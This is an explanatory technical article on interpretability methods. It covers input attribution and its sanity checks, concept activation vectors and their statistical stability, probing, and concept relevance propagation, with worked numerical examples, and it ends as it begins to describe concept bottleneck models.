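# Concept-based explanation and mechanistic interpretability in practice: methods beyond input attribution

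## What input attribution shows and what it leaves out

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. A common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list at a given layer is that layer's activation. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. A transformer, the design behind current language models, handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It holds one vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Training sets the weights automatically, and there are often many millions of them, so the people who built a network can inspect every number in it and still not know why it labelled a photograph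 "cow".

Interpretability researchers try to close that gap, and much of their work relies on gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel and activation, so gradients take little compute.

A second recurring idea is the concept, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. The colour red is a concept, and something people have no word for might be one too. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation $h$ with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $v$ of length one in the same space. The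 dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In two dimensions, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and adding $3v$ to $h$ raises it to 5. Calling $v$ the direction for "striped" means claiming that the dot product is high for striped things and low for others.

A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ picks out just one number. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers moved from neurons to general directions because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

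### Three ways to score an input

Input attribution scores each part of one input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) for its influence on one output. It does not explain what happens inside the network.

The simplest version is the saliency map, which takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel and displays the sizes as a heat map. This method is known to miss some inputs that affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the increase.

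Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 intermediate inputs, averages the results, and multiplies by the distance travelled. In the one-variable network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. The scores always sum to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

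Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, out of $d$ features in the full set $N$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

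The formula measures how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, a widely used software family, mostly relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The analyst also has to decide what "absent" means for a feature, and that decision can change the scores.

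### The same prediction, different credit

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. An applicant with an income rating of 1 and a credit-history rating of 3 scores 1. The baseline is $(0, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and numbers, but without the lending scenario.

Integrated gradients follows the path $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Income is the smaller rating at every step, so the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for history. Income gets an attribution of $1 \times 1 = 1$, and history gets $3 \times 0 = 0$.

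Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding income first leaves the score at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and adding history then raises it to 1. In the other order, adding income raises the score from 0 to 1. Each feature contributes 1 when added second and 0 when added first, so its Shapley value is ½.

A third method, occlusion, resets one feature at a time to the baseline and records how much the score drops. Resetting either feature lowers the score to 0, so both get an attribution of 1.

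| Method | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |

All of these attributions are calculated correctly. An applicant could be told that credit history had nothing to do with the decision or that it accounted for half, and either answer would be a correct output of a respected method. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two rows somewhat subjective. The baseline matters as much as the method. If the same applicant is compared with someone at $(1, 0)$, who has equal income and no credit history, integrated gradients attributes the entire difference in output to credit history. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof that occlusion and the main gradient-based methods give the same attributions when a model behaves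 linearly on the task, which deep networks mostly do not.

### The evidence against relying on the maps

By 2017 researchers had begun testing attribution methods on cases where the right behaviour was known in advance. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant $m$ to every input of a handwritten-digit classifier, which moved the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. They then changed the first-layer bias from $b$ to $b - w^{T}m$. Since $w^{T}(x+m) + b - w^{T}m = w^{T}x + b$, the modified network makes the same prediction for a shifted image as the first network makes for the original.

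Plain gradients gave the same map for both networks. Gradient times input, a popular variant, gave different maps, and so did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. With a black-image baseline, integrated gradients gave matching maps under that shift, but not when the constant was a checkerboard pattern, which then showed up in the explanation. Arguably, the baseline should have moved with the data, which would give the same map for both networks. But the user has to know this, because the heat map doesn't show that the baseline is wrong.

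The best-known test followed a year later. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them with over 95% accuracy, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

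Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces crisp, attractive pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

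Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the attribution map after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores became unrelated to the original almost immediately. The bird stayed visible because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so even random gradients leave an outline of the picture.

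### Replies, and where the argument stands in 2026

Critics have since challenged the test itself. Replying to an earlier workshop version, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that integrated gradients appeared to fail because the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and included black pixels. These pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and score zero under any network when the baseline is black. With signs restored, the correlation fell to zero. They added that this did not show the method to be trustworthy.

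Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that saliency methods had failed the sanity check because of the choice of task. When an image holds only one centred object, a good map of the trained network and a map of a random one may both outline that object. So they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Every method they tried could pass, which they took as a reason to doubt the test's power.

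*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a more fundamental objection. Pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers ignore a patch of lake surface, no network built on them can respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but was better than plain gradients at predicting which regions, when occluded, would hurt the model's score.

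Binder's criticism of the randomisation test seems right as an argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change. It is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when the whole network is random. Researchers still run the test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops one of the original similarity measures because of Binder's criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, applied it to 40 apple images. After the final classifier was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only once earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure, though by Binder's argument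 a faithful map should show some of that similarity.

In practice, attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen this happen. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another. The team then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different kinds of model. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

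In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey find this less troubling. They argue that every method depends on choices about baselines and what it means for a feature to be absent, so methods based on different choices compute different quantities. They recommend reporting these choices along with the map, and they consider the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. This advice is sensible, but it gives little help to the loan officer who wanted to know about the bankruptcy.

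Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks. One can't simply pick the most faithful method, because accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that using larger vision models doesn't consistently make localisation-based explanations better.

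### Where, what and how

Even if all of this were fixed, a heat map would still describe only the input. Samek (2024) argues in *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* that attribution locates the important features but does not show what they are or how the model uses them. A bright patch on a bird's neck could reflect the neck's colour, texture or shape.

Attribution is used to find which parts of a particular input mattered. Concept-based methods are used to find which human ideas the model represents and uses, usually across many inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is used to find which internal steps produced the output. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them.

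An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal value, made to see how the output changes. Interventions matter because a network can hold information that it never uses. For example, a toy classifier's last activation might have two numbers, $h_1$ for animal shape and $h_2$ for the amount of grass, with a "cow" score of $2h_1$. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can read the amount of grass perfectly from $h_2$. The probe works equally well on a second network with the same activations and a score of $2h_1 + h_2$. But changing $h_2$ from 5 to 0 leaves the first network's score unchanged and lowers the second's by 5.

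In a toy model, one could just look at the weights to see how an activation affects the output. In a real network, many nonlinear layers lie between the two, so the practical way to find out is to change the activation and observe the output. If the output changes, the altered value can affect the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues point out that this is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism. An unchanged output is ambiguous because other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one.

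The families of methods overlap. The 2025 NeurIPS tutorial *Explain AI Models* groups feature attribution with the study of internal components because both use perturbations, gradients and local linear approximations. In the formula for integrated gradients, for example, $x$ can be an activation instead of a pixel. Applying attribution to internal features does not make the scores causal. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model, then steered each one to measure its real effect. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many learned directions. When SHAP was used to explain a linear probe, its importance scores correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26, and its agreement on the direction of the effect was near zero. The probe's own weights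 did better on direction, at 0.41.

Concept-based work can become mechanistic, by Barez's criteria, when it adds an intervention. For example, a researcher who has found a direction for "grass", which is a correlational result, can subtract that direction from the activations and measure how the cow score changes.

### Does the classifier rely on the background?

Integrated gradients can estimate how much the background of a photograph, such as the meadow around a cow, contributes to a model's output. If the model's cow score is 10 points higher for the photograph than for the baseline image, and the attributions of the pixels outside the cow sum to 4, the method attributes 4 of those points to the background. This can give an early warning that the model may be relying on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed such a case, in which the method also highlighted the leaf around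 a cabbage butterfly. But the result depends on the baseline, and if the baseline is black, dark background pixels get almost no attribution. The map also doesn't show whether the model responded to grass, the color green, or a fence that happened to be there.

Pasting a cow onto a beach and comparing the scores is a more direct test of whether a model relies on context than input attribution, and it requires no access to the network's internals. Samek shows a detector that finds a frisbee in a photograph with a dog but misses it once the dog is gone. A test like this is probably worth trying first. It can show that the model depends on context in the images tested, but it doesn't identify the concept the model has learned.

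To test whether a model associates grass with cows, a researcher would gather pictures of grass, find the corresponding direction in a layer, and check whether the cow score rises along it over many cow photographs. This is roughly how concept activation vectors work. Removing the direction would then test whether the model uses it. However, the researcher has to think of grass first, and if the real cue is the farm's watermark in the corner, a grass direction will not reveal it.

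The mechanistic method starts with two photographs of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand. An engineer runs the network on both, copies activations from one run into the other one layer at a time (activation patching), and records where the cow score follows the copied background. This can narrow the dependence on background down to particular layers and channels, which the engineer needs to know to repair it. It is the slowest of these methods, and the pathway it finds for one pair of photographs may be one of several.

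## Testing a trained model for a chosen concept

A researcher who suspects that a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them can test this without retraining the network. The standard procedure is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The researcher defines the concept with example images, such as a set of striped objects for "striped". The concept doesn't need to appear in the training labels.

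### The procedure

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation $h(x)$ at one layer. In a convolutional network, flatten the layer's grid of values into one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It finds a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that $v \cdot h(x) + b$ is positive for most concept images and negative for most random ones. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector (CAV).
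4. Take images of the class under study, such as zebras. For each one, compute how fast the class score changes as the activation moves along $v$. If $g_k$ is the part of the network that turns the activation into the score for class $k$, this sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$$

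5. Report the share of class images with a positive sensitivity, where $X_k$ is the set of class images:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

6. Repeat everything with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

The repetition matters because any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two sets of random photographs. But the concept images stay the same in every run, so the test can't show whether someone else's set of striped objects would give the same result. A statistically significant effect can also be small. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

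### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Two striped images have activations (4, 8) and (8, 5), and two random images have (1, 4) and (5, 1). The boundary with the widest margin is $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 = 6.3$, so the CAV is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection onto $v$ is 8.8 for both striped images and 3.8 for both random ones.

Let the zebra score be $g = 6h_2 - h_1^2$. Its gradient is $(-2h_1, 6)$, and the sensitivity is $-1.2h_1 + 4.8$. The third column below gives this sensitivity for four zebra photographs. The last column repeats the calculation for a CAV of $(0.8, 0.6)$, which another draw of random images might have produced.

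| Zebra photograph | Activation | Sensitivity, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ | Sensitivity, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 7) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| B | (2, 5) | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| C | (3, 6) | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| D | (5, 6) | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.75 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for three photographs out of four, not that stripes supply three quarters of the score. The two CAVs are only about 16 degrees apart, yet the result for photograph C changes sign, which changes the conclusion from "stripes help" to "no consistent effect".

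### Early evidence

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. They found expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, but also a link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". Thirty images per concept were enough to connect "arms" with dumbbells. In one layer, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed that result.

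A more demanding test used networks whose behaviour the researchers could check. They trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These results are good evidence for TCAV when there are few candidate cues and the researcher already knows them, which is an easier situation than most audits.

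The same group also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate.

Before trusting a CAV, one can sort new images by how well they align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, apparently because the vector encoded suits.

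### Probes, control tasks and removal

Steps 1 to 3 alone form a linear probe. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples measures how easily a linear classifier can read the concept from a layer. In GoogleNet, colours were readable throughout the network, while objects and people became more readable in later layers. Steps 4 and 5 add the sensitivity test because a network may not use information that a probe can read.

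Probe accuracy has another problem. A probe with thousands of weights can learn labels that have nothing to do with what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets one random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can reach high accuracy on such labels only by memorising them, or so the argument goes. The measure of interest is the gap:

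$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Barez and colleagues note that if the gap is small, one can't tell whether the probe has relied on spurious features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

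But the argument about memorising can fail. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the tag. Its accuracy on the control task was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels. A random tag attached to each word is still a function of the word, and language models represent word identity very well.

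To test whether a probe relies on a shortcut, the control labels have to preserve that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

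Even a selective probe only shows that information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether the model uses a property by erasing it from the representation and measuring how the model's predictions change. To erase a single direction, given by a unit vector $v$, one replaces the representation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$. In practice, one trains a new probe on what remains and repeats until no linear probe can find the property. Removing any direction may hurt the model, so a fair comparison also erases the same number of random directions. In experiments on the language model BERT, the properties that probes detected easily were not necessarily the ones the model depended on to predict words.

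Removing a concept and measuring sensitivity to it can give opposite results for the same image. Photograph D in the example above had a sensitivity of −1.2, so moving its activation slightly in the striped direction would lower its zebra score. Its current score is $36 - 25 = 11$. Removing the striped direction moves the activation from (5, 6) to (0.32, −0.24), and the score drops to about −1.5. Stripes were contributing a great deal to the score, but the photograph already had more than enough of them. TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step from the image's current activation, while removal measures the effect of a large step, possibly to an activation that no real image would produce.

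### How stable is the vector?

A different sample of random images gives a different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) define the variance of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries, and they prove that it falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, tables, text and vision-language models showed the same pattern.

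The reason is easiest to see for difference-of-means vectors, which skip the classifier and subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation:

$$v \propto \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{random}}$$

If the concept images are fixed, all the variation comes from $\mu_{\text{random}}$, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent samples is the variance of one sample divided by $N$.

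Treating the concept images as fixed makes the result look more reliable than it is, because a second researcher would collect different ones. In the fuller formula from *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025), the covariance of the difference of means is $\Sigma_1/n_1 + \Sigma_2/n_2$ for $n_1$ random and $n_2$ concept images. If both sets have the same covariance and start with 50 images each, even an unlimited supply of random images would only halve the total variance. After a few hundred random images, time is better spent finding more examples of the concept.

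Difference-of-means vectors also take little computation. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) propose a version called *FastCAV*, which subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images. In the example, the overall mean is (4.5, 4.5) and the striped mean is (6, 6.5), so the difference is (1.5, 2), which again has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Schnoor and colleagues (2025) showed that FastCAV always points the same way as the plain difference of means and is exactly half as long when the sets are of equal size. The two vectors are therefore identical after scaling to length one.

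In experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier for this purpose. For the image classifier ResNet50, computing a vector took 1.1 seconds instead of 135, and the vector separated concept images from random ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 87% for the support vector machine. Across different sets of random images, the FastCAV vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with one another (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.40 for the support vector machine's vectors. Part of that gap comes from randomness in how the support vector machine was trained. FastCAV's accuracy levelled off at about 60 concept images, which Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend as a minimum.

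### Counting signs

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as $N$ grows, even though the CAV becomes more precise. They attribute this to images whose true sensitivity is close to zero, since even a tiny error in the CAV can change whether such an image counts as 1 or 0. For estimating the direction itself, they recommend computing one difference-of-means vector from as many random images as possible. For a TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging.

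The count also ignores the size of each sensitivity, so values of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and −50 give the same 0.75 as the example. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept explanations, uses a magnitude version that averages the sensitivities instead, which gives 1.5 for the four zebras. The average uses more of the information, but one extreme image can dominate it.

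Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the all-or-nothing votes in *α-TCAV*. Let $\tau_i$ be the standard deviation of image $i$'s sensitivity across CAVs from different samples. The new score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_k(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of class images and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how sharply the votes switch. A very large $\kappa$ gives back the original TCAV. With $\kappa = 1$, and under a Gaussian model of the noise, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If $\tau_i$ is 1.2, a sensitivity that slips from 0.01 to −0.01 moves its vote from 0.503 to 0.497 instead of from 1 to 0.

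For a difference-of-means vector, the fraction in the formula can be computed by projecting all the concept and random activations onto the image's gradient. The fraction equals the difference between the two groups' mean projections, divided by the standard error of that difference. This method doesn't require a large covariance matrix.

*α-TCAV* disagrees with Wenkmann and Garreau about splitting the images into batches. Smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pull the expected score towards 0.5. If the true sensitivity of an image is two standard errors above zero when all the images go into one CAV, the expected vote is 0.98. Splitting the same images into five batches lowers it to 0.81. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, a single CAV gives the same expected score as $s$ separate runs, with no larger variance. The paper tested this on bird photographs with ten attributes, ten species and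 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The matched score had the lowest variance, the original TCAV had the highest, and the rankings of concepts barely changed.

The smooth score reduces the problem without removing it. For an image on which the concept has exactly zero effect, the paper's Gaussian model gives these variances, whatever the number of images:

| Score for one image | Variance at zero true effect |
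|---|---|
| Original TCAV | 0.25 |
| Average of five TCAV runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.03 |
| α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ | 0.08 |

The calibrated score can still take any value between 0 and 1 for a concept that has no effect, because it measures the strength of evidence about the sign of the sensitivity. In a notebook, the most informative approach is probably to compute one CAV from all the images and plot the sensitivities with their standard errors beside whichever score is reported.

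### Choosing the comparison images

The CAV also depends on the comparison images, which the analyst chooses and which have nothing to do with the concept. In the difference-of-means formula, they contribute half of the vector. Schnoor and colleagues exploited this dependence in a 2025 attack. For each class, they chose which way to push the sensitivities, then optimised the CAV to move as many of them as possible in that direction. They could change the scores of three classes on a ResNet-18 classifier. The attack operates on vectors inside the network, so it shows a worst case and doesn't establish that someone could get the same result by choosing plausible-looking photographs. Still, it means a TCAV score is hard to interpret without its comparison images, so an auditor should ask for both.

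The choice of comparison images also affects how accurate a CAV is. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for the features that dermatologists look for. The CAVs separated images with a feature from random skin images with only 50–65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. CAVs for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. A CAV with 55% accuracy barely separates the two sets of images, so there is no basis for interpreting its TCAV score.

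The type of classifier can also distort the direction. Suppose $h_1$ holds stripes plus the photograph's brightness, and $h_2$ holds brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts $h_2$ from $h_1$, so its vector points along $(1, -1)$. If the class score depends only on $h_2$ and increases with it, the derivative along this vector is negative, and TCAV indicates that stripes count against the class when they have no effect. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call signals like brightness distractors and recommend pattern-based CAVs, which model how the activation changes with the concept instead of how best to separate the two sets of examples. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern-based CAV is the difference between the sets' mean activations. Here it gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$, as long as average brightness is the same in both sets.

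### Correlated concepts and disagreeing layers

If the striped photographs also contain more grass than the random ones, the difference of means will include grass, and no choice of formula will fully prevent this. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a weakness that CAVs share with probes, because the score for one concept includes the contribution of others that tend to occur with it.

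Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the effect with *Elements*, a dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. A network trained on this version had to recognise striped triangles, and "red" got a high TCAV score even though colour is irrelevant to that task. The researchers conclude that the score is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This result supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because when all red shapes are triangles, a network could use red as extra evidence and still make no mistakes. Testing the network on red striped squares would be more direct.

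Cosine similarity between CAVs is a useful warning that concepts are correlated in the training data, since it rose as the link between red and triangles became stronger. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs are a partial remedy. They compare the concept with related concepts instead of random images, such as striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. Matching the concept and comparison sets works on the same principle. For its bird data, *α-TCAV* also compares birds with and without an attribute within each species and averages the differences. The results could differ considerably from those of the pooled comparison, so some of what looked like an attribute was due to the mix of species.

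The choice of layer can also reverse a conclusion. In *Elements*, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though probes could read shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. In a ResNet-50, only the penultimate convolutional layer tested linked stripes to tigers and leopards. Results from different layers disagreed completely for only 5.5% of concept–class pairs in *Elements* and 2.1% in the ResNet-50, but they disagreed substantially for 23% and 14%, respectively.

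Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. A CAV for "striped" in an early layer is therefore a different test from one in a late layer, so it is sensible to report results for several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) also found disagreement between layers. It uses the penultimate layer as an approximation to save computing time, but the user still has to check whether earlier layers would give a different answer.

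### Adding location

A CAV in a convolutional layer has a separate weight for each position in the image, so it can represent "stripes on the left" if that is where the example images have their stripes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the size of the weights at each position to check for this. But the plot describes only the vector, and TCAV itself does not show where the concept mattered in a particular photograph.

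Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, supplies one. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$, it receives that share of $j$'s relevance. CRP adds a filter:

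$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen concept and 0 otherwise. A unit with relevance 8 that received 3 from one source and 1 from another passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second, or nothing to either if the filter excludes it. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heat map for one concept, and its sum measures how much that concept contributed to the score. The ordinary heat map is the sum of such maps over all the units in a layer.

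The concepts in CRP are usually channels, the parts of a convolutional layer that each respond to one kind of pattern across the image. The user interprets a channel by looking at the images in which it was most relevant. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head. CRP separated this into channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes", and showed that a dotted texture on the body mattered most. In another case, channels that respond to written characters were detecting a watermark on pictures of safes. Switching off the 20 most relevant of these channels lowered the model's confidence but did not decide the classification.

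In a user study, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they correctly identified 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it hadn't, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM. Participants using integrated gradients performed close to chance but were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the methods.

CRP starts from channels the network already has, so it can reveal a watermark nobody thought to look for, but the name given to each channel is the user's interpretation. *ConEx*, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), locates a concept that has its own CAV. It averages the CAV's weights over all positions to get one weight per channel, then uses these weights to map where the concept appears. It multiplies this map by the relevance for the class, blanks out the marked region and measures how far the class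 probability falls. Blanking out the region is an intervention on the image, and it removes everything else there along with the concept.

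## Models that predict through labelled concepts

A concept activation vector is only useful if the network has already learned something close to the concept. Developers who know in advance which concepts matter can train the network on them instead. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts its answer from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to have one neuron per concept, and added a training loss that pushes each neuron towards its concept's label. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer. Labelling is the main extra work the method requires, although the finished model can make predictions without concept labels.

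### Three training schemes

Let $g$ be the stage that turns an input $x$ into concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$, and let $f$ be the stage that turns those scores into an answer. Each training example has an input $x$, true concepts $c$ and a true answer $y$. The loss $L_C$ measures errors in the predicted concepts, and $L_Y$ measures errors in the predicted answer.

Independent training fits each stage to the human labels separately:

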